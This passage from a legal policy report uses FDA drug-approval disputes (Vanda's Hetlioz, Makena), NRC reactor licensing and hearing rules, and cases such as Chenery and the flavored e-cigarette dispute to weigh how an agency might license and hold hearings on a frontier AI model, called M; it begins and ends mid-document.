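Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, the maker of Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor, challenged this procedure after the FDA withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The statute promised an "opportunity for hearing," but the Court reasoned that Congress could not have wanted one when the company's own papers showed that it was bound to lose. The Court said many such hearings would be "an exercise in futility" and would keep the agency from removing ineffective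 drugs. Lawyers call deciding a case this way summary judgment, after the similar procedure in court.

The U.S. Supreme Court thought Hynson had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. It was easier to justify refusing one to a company like the maker of some citrus-based products in a companion case, which the Court noted had submitted no adequate and well-controlled investigations.

The FDA went on to use summary judgment routinely. In a 2025 statement reported by Pharmaceutical Executive, Vanda Pharmaceuticals' chief executive, Mihael Polymeropoulos, said the agency had denied every request for a hearing on a new drug's approval for at least ten years. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that companies have not regularly requested hearings, and that even justifying a denial takes the FDA considerable resources. A company with weak data can usually help its application more by running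 another trial than by arguing about the old one. It may also be reluctant to fight an agency that will review its next drug.

### The jet lag case

In 2018, Vanda applied to sell its drug Hetlioz, already on the market for a rare sleep disorder, for jet lag as well. The FDA's drug center turned the application down in 2019. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute* reported that a court ordered the agency in 2024 to decide or hold a hearing, after the application had been pending for almost 2,000 days. The FDA then refused both the application and the hearing.

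In each of Vanda's three main trials, people who took the drug slept better by the trial's main measure, and the difference was statistically significant. But the FDA, following the standard diagnostic manual for sleep disorders, defined jet lag as both disturbed sleep and impaired functioning the next day. For next-day functioning, Vanda relied mostly on questionnaires in which people rated how sleepy or alert they felt.

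The FDA and Vanda disagreed about whether feeling alert on a questionnaire shows that a person is functioning well. The FDA said Vanda had simply assumed that it does, but Vanda had submitted detailed statements from sleep experts, who cited studies connecting the ratings to mental performance. The FDA objected to some of those studies because the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese, and it claimed that people might not understand that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert." The two sides also disagreed about statistics. Vanda had not specified in advance how it would analyze some of the results, which makes a false positive more likely. One of Vanda's experts combined the three trials and calculated that this risk was negligible, but the FDA did not directly answer him in its decision.

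In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit set aside the FDA's refusal to give Vanda a hearing in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. The court rejected Vanda's argument that every applicant gets a hearing, because *Hynson* had interpreted almost the same words differently. But the FDA can skip the hearing only if the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient," a test from an earlier case about an animal drug, *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*. Vanda's experts had given specific reasons and cited research. The FDA might have been right about the science, but it must hold a hearing before it decides when qualified experts disagree in this way.

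The court said it would defer more if the FDA had refused because the company broke a precise requirement. This gives an AI agency a reason to define in advance what counts as a proper test. If its regulations require at least ten outside experts to try to break the model's safeguards, and M's developer used four, a hearing would have nothing to resolve. If they require only "adequate" testing, and two teams of evaluators disagree about whether M's was adequate, the developer would have a good claim to a hearing under *Vanda*.

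After the first refusal, Vanda offered to settle for approval only for the insomnia that comes with jet lag. The FDA said this offer came too late, and the court again agreed with the agency. An AI developer that would accept a limited release, for example only to hospitals and banks, would be wise to propose it in the original application.

After Vanda won the right to a hearing, the FDA agreed in October 2025 to review the application again, but refused it again in January 2026. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz* reported that, according to Vanda, the agency acknowledged the positive results but said the trials were not similar enough to real jet travel. Two of the three main trials had taken place in a laboratory.

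On March 2, 2026, the FDA granted Vanda a formal hearing, the first on a drug approval in more than 40 years, according to Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Grants Vanda Drug Approval Hearing for Sleep Drug*. An administrative law judge presides, and the issue is whether Vanda has provided substantial evidence that the drug treats jet lag. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request* (2026), the FDA scheduled a prehearing conference for July 20. By then, nearly seven years had passed since the first refusal, during which Vanda could not market the drug for jet lag.

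Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA’s Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) predicted that the ruling could set off "an avalanche of challenges" to the FDA's refusals to hold hearings. That seems doubtful if a company must expect to wait this long. Hogan Lovells predicts, more modestly, that the FDA may become more willing to settle disputes before a company asks for a hearing.

### Makena: twelve years on the market

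Vanda could not market its drug for jet lag while it argued with the FDA. But when the FDA wants to withdraw an approval, the drug normally stays on sale during the argument, as happened with Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth.

The first large trial enrolled 463 pregnant women in the United States who had previously given birth early. About 37 percent of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. The difference was large, but the placebo group's rate was unusually high. The trial also didn't show that the babies were healthier, which was the purpose of preventing early births.

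The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 under accelerated approval, a procedure for serious conditions. This procedure lets the agency accept an effect on a substitute measure (here, fewer births before 37 weeks) if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must usually run another trial to confirm the benefit.

That trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. The company announced in March 2019 that it had failed:

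| Result in PROLONG | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Serious complications or death of the newborn | Between 5% and 6% | Between 5% and 6% |

The trial's results for early birth were statistically compatible with anything from a 29 percent reduction in risk to a 26 percent increase, so it couldn't rule out some benefit. The company argued that most of the women in PROLONG lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of early birth than the women in the first trial, so the drug might still help those at highest risk. The FDA's drug center looked for a group that the drug helped and didn't find convincing evidence of one.

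In October 2019 an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 in favor of withdrawing Makena. The drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing. The FDA held it over three days in October 2022, and it was less formal than the one Vanda obtained. A presiding officer ran the hearing, the company and the drug center presented their cases, and an advisory committee questioned both. All 15 committee members agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and 14 voted to take Makena off the market.

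By March 2023 the company, Covis Pharma, was willing to withdraw the drug but wanted several months to wind down sales. Commissioner Robert Califf and the FDA's chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, refused and withdrew the approval immediately, on April 6, 2023. Makena had been on sale for twelve years, including four after the failed trial. Throughout that time, pregnant women received weekly injections that had side effects and no demonstrated benefit to their babies.

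Under the accelerated approval law, the FDA can withdraw a drug if the required trial "fails to verify" the predicted benefit. The drug center therefore didn't have to prove that Makena was useless. The required trial, PROLONG, plainly failed to verify the benefit, so the four-year delay was mostly procedural.

An ordinary approval is harder to withdraw, but the company still carries much of the burden. Under section 355, the agency must have new information that, together with the old evidence, leaves no substantial evidence that the drug works. In *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (1974), a case about a growth hormone for livestock, the D.C. Circuit explained that the corresponding provision on safety requires the agency to first produce new evidence that raises a real question about safety. Only then does the company have to show that the product is safe. This report calls the agency's burden a burden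 of production and the company's the burden of proof.

| The FDA wants to | What the agency needs | What the company needs to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new drug | A gap in the company's evidence | Adequate safety tests and substantial evidence that the drug works |
| Refuse a hearing on the drug | A conclusive flaw in the company's evidence | A specific, supported dispute about a fact that matters |
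| Withdraw an ordinary approval because the drug doesn't work | New information that leaves the evidence too weak | Evidence that still passes the test |
| Withdraw an accelerated approval after a failed trial | A required trial that did not confirm the benefit | A good argument that the trial did confirm it, or that the drug should stay anyway |

Under the APA, an agency that wants to revoke a permit normally has the burden of proof. Congress can make that burden much lighter by choosing what the agency has to prove, as it did in the drug statute. An AI statute that allowed the agency to revoke M's permit only when M is dangerous would require evidence of danger. If the statute instead allowed revocation when there is no longer adequate evidence that M's safeguards work, one good study in which researchers broke them might be enough.

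The withdrawal procedure can be slow even with a lighter burden of proof. In December 2022 Congress simplified it and let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before granting accelerated approval. The health secretary could already suspend an approval immediately for an imminent hazard, but an injection that is probably ineffective is unlikely to count as one.

### Does the comparison with AI models work?

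A drug application covers a particular use, so the FDA could refuse Hetlioz for jet lag while leaving it on sale for another disorder. M has no fixed list of uses. The same model might draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and customers will find uses that its developer never considered. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they are trained and can lose their licenses, whereas anyone can type a question into M.

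This is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to weigh benefits against risks, since it doesn't know what most of the benefits will be, but it matters less if the regulator asks only about serious harm. Customers can judge whether M writes good letters, so the government probably has no reason to require proof of effectiveness. The rules on adequate and well-controlled investigations were written for effectiveness, so the better model for an AI statute is the drug statute's wording on safety, "all methods reasonably applicable." That wording could cover many kinds of harm and would become stricter as researchers developed better tests, though developers would complain that it is vague.

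Drug regulators consider a drug's effect on patients, but like AI regulators, they may also consider the harm its users cause to other people. In 2017, the FDA asked the maker of the painkiller Opana ER to stop selling it because people were injecting it, which had contributed to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. The company complied. The FDA had evidence of actual abuse, but an agency deciding on an unreleased model would have to predict misuse.

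Measuring the danger is harder. In PROLONG, researchers could count early births and sick babies. Evaluators can count how many practice networks M breaks into, but this is a substitute measure, like births before 37 weeks in the first Makena trial. Nobody can run the equivalent of PROLONG, which would mean giving M to randomly chosen criminals and counting their attacks. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with or without M. This would show whether M helps the volunteers, but it wouldn't directly show what criminals would do with M, especially since criminals, unlike diseases, will look for whatever the evaluators missed.

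Every Makena injection was supposed to have the same composition, and a manufacturer needs the FDA's approval to make a major change. M's developer can keep the model's weights fixed, but M's behavior also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, and the filters that check its answers, all of which the developer may change every week. If anyone can download M, users can retrain it too. An agency licensing M would have to decide whether the permit covers the weights or the whole product, and which changes need a new permit.

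Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised several of these objections in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. But they thought better testing methods and experience with other AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

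Supporters of licensing have reasonable answers about composition. The FDA regulates medical devices that contain AI, and since 2022 it has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can make the planned changes without a new application. A permit for M could similarly let the developer improve M's filters freely but require new tests before giving M control of new tools.

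*Certified Safe* avoids some of the trouble with uses and endpoints by borrowing mostly from aircraft certification rather than drug approval. Under its proposal, a developer would need permission before starting a training run above some large amount of computation. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for deploying it and the safety measures the developer had to maintain afterward. *Certified Safe* also argues that licensing is practical for AI because only a few companies can afford to train such models, and because the developers know much more about them than the government does.

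That last point is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, whoever writes the tests. A drug company runs its own trials because it has the drug, the money and the data, and M's developer is in the same position. But the developer has an incentive to test M leniently, so the agency would need the underlying results, as the FDA does when a drug company asks for a hearing.

The weakest part of the proposal is its list of requirements. The proposal counts writing a complete list, and creating reliable experiments for each requirement, among its five main challenges, and it urges governments and companies to start improving evaluations well before licensing begins. The drug system works because a company with a good drug can usually run a trial that will satisfy the FDA. If no test could satisfy the AI agency that a powerful model was safe enough, M's developer could not get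 a permit however safe M was, and neither could any other developer. The agency could avoid this by accepting weaker evidence at first and requiring more after release, as the FDA did with Makena. It would then need a much faster way to withdraw permits, and if anyone could download the model, withdrawal might still come too late to matter.

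## How does the NRC decide on one reactor, and who has to prove what?

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). As with a new drug, the company has to prove its case, but outsiders have a much larger role in reactor licensing. People who live near a planned reactor can demand a hearing from the NRC, whereas a patients' group that thinks a new drug is dangerous has no right to one before the FDA approves it. If the reactor's neighbors raise a specific enough objection, the company has to overcome it with evidence.

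### From application to permit

In March 2024, TerraPower applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. It used the NRC's older, two-step procedure, in which a company needs a construction permit to build the plant and then an operating license to start it. A company can also apply for both at once.

NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review. Engineers then compare each part of it with the agency's requirements. If they can't tell whether a cooling pump would keep working after an earthquake, they may check the company's calculations or send the company a "request for additional information," which it answers in writing. Finally, the staff publish a safety evaluation that explains whether the design meets the requirements.

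The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, gives a second opinion. A rule the NRC announced in November 2026 focuses the committee's work on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The NRC staff finished their safety evaluation for TerraPower in December 2025, after about twenty months, and the commissioners who head the agency approved the permit in March 2026.

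Before the NRC grants a construction permit, it must hold a hearing even if nobody objects. These "mandatory hearings" used to come after the staff's review, so the commissioners could check whether the review was adequate. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the NRC moved to hold them near the beginning instead, with more emphasis on exchanging information with the public. This may save time, but commissioners can't use an early hearing to test conclusions the staff haven't reached.

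The two-step procedure lets a company start building before it has proved everything. In *Power Reactor Development Co.* (1961), labor unions objected that the government had allowed construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit while important safety questions were still open. They feared that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating license once the company had spent so much. The Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company was building at its own risk and still had to show that the reactor was safe before running it. The reactor got its license, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

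A two-step license for AI would similarly let a developer train Model M before proving that M is safe to release, and officials might face the same pressure after the developer had spent a billion dollars.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a plant will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The agency's regulations express this as a finding of "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering the public, and neither phrase has a numerical definition.

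Opponents of nuclear plants have tried to make the standard stricter or more exact. One group challenging the North Anna plant in Virginia, which stood on a geological fault, argued that "reasonable assurance" meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976). In a 1987 case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the same court said that "adequate protection" does not mean zero risk. But it held that the NRC can't consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate.

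The fullest argument over putting a number on reasonable assurance concerned Oyster Creek, an old plant in New Jersey. The steel shell around its reactor had corroded. When the owner applied to run the plant for another twenty years, citizens' groups argued that it planned to measure the shell too rarely. They wanted 95 percent confidence that the steel was still thick enough. In 2009 the Commission refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95 percent or any other figure. It said the standard was based on sound technical judgment about the particular case and compliance with its regulations. A federal appeals court upheld the license renewal in 2011.

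The NRC calculates the probability of accidents, and one of its benchmarks is that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If each of the country's roughly 95 reactors exactly met that benchmark, one of them would suffer such damage about once a century. But the calculation for a reactor combines the failure rates of pumps and valves, which engineers know from experience, with much less certain estimates of human error and rare earthquakes. The agency therefore relies heavily on detailed engineering requirements, such as backup systems and safety margins, and ordinarily presumes a plant is safe enough if it meets them.

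"Reasonable assurance" works fairly well for reactors because of these requirements. If Congress told an AI agency to find reasonable assurance that M was safe, but nobody had written equivalent requirements for models, the developer wouldn't know what it had to prove, and a court would struggle to tell whether the agency had made a mistake.

### How an outsider gets a hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2239*) requires the NRC to hold a hearing when it grants, suspends, revokes or amends a license, if "any person whose interest may be affected" requests one. For a new power reactor, the agency usually presumes that people living within about 50 miles have such an interest.

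A neighbor also needs at least one "contention," which is a specific objection to the application. Under section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations, in the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, the neighbor must state the issue precisely and briefly explain its basis. The issue must be within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the NRC has to make. The neighbor must also give the facts or expert opinions behind the objection, with sources, and show a genuine dispute by identifying what is wrong with the application or missing from it.

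If a neighbor wrote only that a planned reactor might flood, the NRC would reject the contention. It would probably accept a contention that the application relies on rainfall records ending in 1990 and that, according to an attached hydrologist's report, more recent storms would put the cooling pumps under two meters of water.

The NRC began demanding this much in 1989. Before then, opponents could get a hearing with a vaguer objection and look for the evidence later. The rule saves the agency from holding hearings on empty complaints, but it may also keep a neighbor who can't afford a hydrologist from ever questioning the company's figures.

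Once the NRC accepts the contention, the neighbor becomes an "intervenor," a party to the case. The company has the burden of proof, which section 2.325 of the regulations normally places on "the applicant or the proponent of an order." The intervenor therefore has only a burden of production, which means offering enough evidence to put the issue in dispute. If the evidence about the pumps is evenly balanced, the company loses on that issue.

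Three judges usually sit as an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. One is an expert in running hearings, and the other two have technical or other expertise suited to the dispute. A board for M might include a computer security specialist, who could follow an argument about test methods with less explanation than a single administrative law judge would need. The board decides the contentions, while the staff continue to review everything nobody has contested.

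### How formal the hearing has to be

Reactor hearings once resembled trials, with long exchanges of evidence beforehand and lawyers cross-examining the experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) moved most of them to a less formal procedure. The parties must disclose relevant documents without waiting for a request, but they can't take depositions. They submit testimony in writing, and the judges ask most of the questions.

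Under the regulations, the trial-type procedure applies to a reactor license dispute when the board must decide what happened in the past and an eyewitness may not be credible, or when somebody's motive or intent matters. It is also the normal procedure for enforcement cases. An AI agency that copied this division would hold a formal hearing on whether M's developer had hidden a bad test result, and a less formal one on whether the test was a good one.

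Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, challenged the 2004 rule. They argued that Congress had meant section 189a to guarantee a formal hearing, although the section doesn't contain the words "on the record." In *Citizens Awareness Network Inc v. United States* (2004), the First Circuit didn't decide that question because it found that the new procedure met even the APA's requirements for formal hearings. The APA gives parties no general right to depositions, and the NRC assured the court that its boards would allow cross-examination wherever the APA requires it. The court warned that the rule could be challenged again if the boards didn't do so.

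Judge Kermit Lipez agreed with the result but criticized the NRC for changing its position. When it wrote the rule, the agency said it didn't have to meet the APA's standard for formal hearings, but in court it argued that it had met that standard. In a passage that NIRS quotes, Lipez wrote that the NRC's victory should be "a cause for self-examination rather than jubilation." For AI, the case means that Congress could require a formal hearing on M without requiring a long one.

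### What the agency can't keep out

The NRC has more freedom over how it holds a hearing than over what the hearing covers. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it began requiring plants to rehearse an emergency with local officials before running at full power. It considered the results when deciding on a license, but adopted a rule that excluded them from the licensing hearing.

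In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit struck this rule down. Section 189a entitles affected people to a hearing on anything the agency considers material to its licensing decision. The NRC argued that opponents could ask it to reopen the hearing after a bad rehearsal, but the court thought this was no substitute because the agency could refuse. The APA's exception for decisions that rest solely on tests did not apply either, because judging a rehearsal meant resolving conflicting observations and deciding which witnesses to believe, which is the purpose of a hearing.

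If an AI agency with a similar statute held its hearing on M in May and ran the decisive safeguards test in June, it would have to let people dispute the result. But it could decide that only a serious failure in the test mattered, and limit a hearing on the test to whether one had occurred. The court allowed the NRC that option for emergency rehearsals. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Vermont Yankee* and *Baltimore Gas* also allow the NRC to settle some issues for all reactors by rule.

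Outsiders have fewer rights after a plant gets its license. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the agency had ordered the owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to produce a plan for improving its management. The state's attorney general wanted a hearing to argue that the order was too weak, but the D.C. Circuit let the NRC confine any hearing to whether it should have issued the order at all. Anyone can petition the agency to take further action against a plant, but petitioners have no right to a hearing, and courts generally won't review a refusal. If Congress followed this approach for AI, a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in M a week after its release would have much less power than one who found it a week before.

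### The Oklo denial

The NRC can also turn down an application without any hearing on whether the reactor is safe. In March 2020 the California company Oklo applied to build and run the Aurora, a reactor that would produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity at Idaho National Laboratory. A typical American reactor produces around 1,000 megawatts. Oklo thought such a small reactor could cause little harm even in a serious accident, and it wanted the NRC to review the design accordingly.

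The staff accepted the application for review in June 2020 and focused on a few basic matters before planning the rest of their work. These included the "maximum credible accident," the worst accident that Oklo considered believable, and how Oklo had decided which parts of the plant were important to safety. The staff asked Oklo for information, and Oklo submitted further reports in 2021. On January 6, 2022, the NRC denied the application, saying that Oklo had repeatedly failed to give substantive answers on these and other topics.

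Both gaps affected much of the remaining review. If there was a worse accident that Oklo had not considered, proof that the Aurora would survive a loss of cooling would be weak evidence that the reactor was safe. Parts that matter for safety also have to meet stricter standards of quality and testing, and the staff couldn't check whether Oklo was following those standards until they knew which parts the standards covered.

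The NRC can license a reactor only if it finds reasonable assurance of safety, and the applicant has to supply the information for that finding. So much information about Oklo's Aurora reactor was missing that the staff couldn't responsibly conclude that it was safe or that it was dangerous. The regulations allow the staff to deny an application when the company doesn't answer their requests in time. They denied Oklo's without finding that the Aurora was unsafe, and the denial was "without prejudice," so the company could apply again.

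An AI agency could likewise refuse M a permit if the developer had tested only whether M writes convincing scam emails and never explained why it hadn't tested for attacks on computer networks. This power is easy to abuse, since an agency that doesn't want to decide can always ask another question. Oklo waited 22 months for a denial that settled nothing about its design. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the agency to explain which required finding each question relates to, and by entitling the developer to a quick ruling on whether its answer is good enough. The agency should also publish its standard questions in advance, although an unusual model, like an unusual reactor, will still raise some that nobody foresaw.

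### Faster reviews since 2024

The NRC's reviews have become much shorter. The agency took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Kairos Power applied in July 2023 to build Hermes 2, a pair of small test reactors in Tennessee, and had its permits by November 2024.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to work faster, and in May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set fixed deadlines. The order allows 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor, whereas the act allowed 25 months for certain combined license applications, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Other applications, including those to keep an existing reactor running, get one year. The NRC's *Streamlining the NRC’s Contested Hearing Process* explains that the agency wants to meet these deadlines even when someone contests the license.

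Hearings were still slow under the less formal procedure of 2004. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes them as "formalistic, lengthy and costly." The NRC's model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary stage, but in practice it took substantially longer, partly because the hearing waited for the staff to finish their own review.

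A new rule that took effect on December 3, 2026 ends most of that waiting. Hearings will start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts a contention, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule applies only to proceedings announced on or after its effective date, so nobody yet knows whether boards can keep to the schedule. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an article for investors, gives the main deadlines. Together with the existing time limits for written answers, they add up to the NRC's published targets:

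| Stage | Standard track, such as a reactor with no previously approved design | Focused track, such as most license renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders request a hearing | 60 days | 45 days |
| The company and staff answer, and the outsiders reply | 32 days | 32 days |
| The board rules on the request | 35 days | 30 days |
| The board decides the contentions | 135 days | 110 days |
| Total | 262 days | 217 days |

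An expedited track, for cases such as small increases in a reactor's power, should take 147 to 162 days. Boards can extend their decision deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances."

The rule doesn't change who can intervene, what a contention must contain, or what a company must prove to get a license. The NRC had proposed making outsiders submit more of their evidence at the start, but dropped this after receiving comments. The earlier hearing may still be harder for outsiders, because an intervenor who has to argue before the staff publish their safety evaluation can't use any weaknesses the staff find. But the board can wait if the staff aren't ready to take a position, and an intervenor can raise a new contention later if it depends on materially different information that wasn't available before.

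The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists final rules on reactor licensing and radiation protection for February 2027. These rules could affect what a company has to prove and how quickly.

### Outsiders and deadlines for AI

An AI agency would have good reasons to let outsiders contest M's permit. Its staff might have only a few weeks with the model, and an independent researcher might know a way around M's safeguards that the staff hadn't tried. The NRC's division of burdens would suit that situation. The researcher would have to produce evidence of a specific weakness, and the developer would have to prove that the weakness was harmless or had been fixed.

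It is less clear who should have this right. A reactor has neighbors, but M could harm anyone with a bank account, so a rule based on affected interests might let in everybody or nobody. Another NRC rule would work better. Once somebody has earned a hearing, the agency may admit others who lack the usual interest, based partly on whether they would help develop "a sound record." A researcher with a working attack on M would qualify under that test, but someone who simply disliked AI would not.

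Congress would also have to decide whether competitors can contest M's license, since they may know a great deal about M's weaknesses but would profit from delay. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's refusal to let a radioactive waste company contest its competitors' licenses. An AI agency could exclude competitors as parties but still accept their test results and let its staff decide whether to use them.

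The biggest practical obstacle for outsiders is access to the model. A hydrologist can study a river without the power company's permission, but nobody outside the developer can test an unreleased model unless the developer or the agency provides it. If the statute required contentions as specific as the NRC's and gave outsiders only a written summary of M, hardly anyone could meet the standard. Congress could require the developer, when it applies for a license, to give access to M to some qualified evaluators who agree to keep what they learn confidential.

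Evidence from the government's own use of a model could help too. In October 2026, the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies rely on test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has tested. The company must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). M's developer could likewise submit results from a military trial, but it should have to disclose any such differences, for example if the military's copy had different safeguards or only trained staff could use it.

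Hearings would not be very expensive by the standards of frontier AI. The NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests, and estimates that under the new rule everyone involved will spend $46.5 million a year on them, or about $3 million per proceeding. Delay would cost M's developer far more. An 18-month review is short compared with a new power reactor's license, which lasts up to 40 years. But if M were worth selling for only one year, a 262-day hearing would take up more than 70 percent of that year.

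An AI agency would therefore need a much tighter schedule. It could allow two weeks for objections, a week for the developer's answer, a week to decide whether to hold a hearing, and thirty days for the hearing and decision. That comes to 58 days, most of which could overlap with the staff's own review. Two weeks is probably enough for evaluators who have already been testing M, but not for anyone new to it. The schedule would fail if every hearing repeated the same general arguments, such as whether a standard test of safeguards is reliable, so the agency would need to settle as many of those as it could beforehand.

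## Which questions can a rule settle, and which must be decided model by model?

An AI agency can shorten the hearing on Model M by settling the general questions in a rule beforehand, but M may be ready before the rule is. M's developer would then argue that the agency can't deny M a license for failing a standard the agency hasn't written.

### Refusing a product without a rule

In the leading case against the developer, managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility company, bought some of its preferred stock while it was reorganizing under a 1935 statute. They expected to exchange that stock for more than 10 percent of the common stock in the new company. The SEC had to approve the plan. It found no fraud, and no rule prohibited the purchases, but it required the managers to give up the stock for roughly what they had paid.

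The SEC first relied on court decisions about the duties of company directors, but the Supreme Court held in 1943 that those decisions did not support the SEC's ruling. The SEC then reached the same result from the statute and its own experience. It reasoned that even honest managers have a dangerous conflict of interest when they buy stock during a reorganization they control. The managers argued that the SEC could ban such purchases only through a general rule for future reorganizations.

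In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the SEC had to accept or reject the plan in front of it, and that the lack of a rule was no reason to accept a plan the statute didn't allow. The Court said that agencies should make new policy by rule as much as possible. But an agency may not have foreseen a problem, may know too little about it to commit to a rule, or may find that it varies too much from case to case for a rule to cover. The Court therefore left the choice between a rule and an order "primarily in the informed discretion" of the agency.

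A standard announced in an order applies to what the company has already done, which can be unfair. The Court said this unfairness must be weighed against the harm of a result that defeats the statute. M's developer might have spent a billion dollars on training before the agency announced the standard, but the agency could reply that releasing a dangerous model would be worse.

In a dissent excerpted in Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003), Justice Jackson mocked the majority for trusting the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem the agency had never faced. An AI agency would be open to the same criticism if it cited its expertise when refusing to license the first model of a new kind.

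The Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974) extended *Chenery* to an agency that might be departing from its earlier decisions. A union wanted to represent 25 buyers in a company's purchasing department, and the Labor Board ordered an election. An appeals court thought the Board had to make a rule first, because the Board had treated buyers as managers in earlier cases. The Supreme Court held that the Board had misunderstood which managers the labor law covers, but that it could decide the status of these buyers without a rule. It reasoned that buyers' duties vary so much between companies that a general standard might not be workable. It also noted that nobody faced a fine for having relied on the Board's earlier decisions, and it left open the possibility that an agency might sometimes abuse its discretion by deciding case by case.

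An agency that announces a new standard while deciding a case must apply it to the party in that case. In 1966 the Labor Board announced, while deciding a dispute, that employers would have to give unions a list of their workers, but only in future elections. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), six Supreme Court justices thought the Board should have used rulemaking to adopt this requirement. An AI agency therefore shouldn't license M and announce in the same decision that every later model will need an outside test.

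### The flavored e-cigarettes

The Supreme Court returned to these questions in 2025, in a case about e-cigarettes. A 2009 statute bars companies from selling a new tobacco product unless they show the FDA that it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health." The agency must consider how many smokers the product will help to quit and how many nonsmokers will take it up. In 2016 the FDA applied the statute to e-cigarettes, which were already on sale, and let companies keep selling them while preparing applications. A court set a deadline of September 9, 2020. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products.

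Two of these companies, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, made liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry." They had only the statute, a proposed rule and the FDA's informal guidance to go on when deciding what to submit. At a public meeting in 2018, the FDA said on a slide that it required no specific studies. In guidance the next year, it acknowledged that there might be little research on such new products and said it would consider other valid scientific evidence. But it warned that reviews of published research were "a less robust form of support." It also said that companies' plans for keeping the products away from children would be critical.

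Triton and Vapetasia submitted a literature review they had paid for jointly with other companies. Vapetasia added a survey in which 83 percent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking. Both also submitted marketing plans with age checks and quantity limits.

In July 2021, FDA officials wrote in an internal memo that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. They replaced the memo with a more flexible one in August, then withdrew the replacement eight days later. The FDA then refused both companies' applications, saying they had no randomized trial, cohort study or other "reliable and robust" evidence that sweet flavors helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did. It had not evaluated their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency." In its first wave of decisions,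 the agency refused about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. That October, after refusing the two companies' applications, it issued its final rule on what an application must contain.

The companies sued. In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo" (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). Five other appeals courts had sided with the FDA and one had not, according to the National Law Review.

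In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Fifth Circuit's judgment. Justice Alito asked whether the FDA had changed its position and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons for it. An agency that changes its position must also consider how heavily people relied on the old policy.

| Issue | What the FDA told companies beforehand | What it did | The Supreme Court's answer |
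|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | It required no particular study, but other evidence had to be rigorous | Refused applications with no trial, cohort study or equally reliable evidence | No change |
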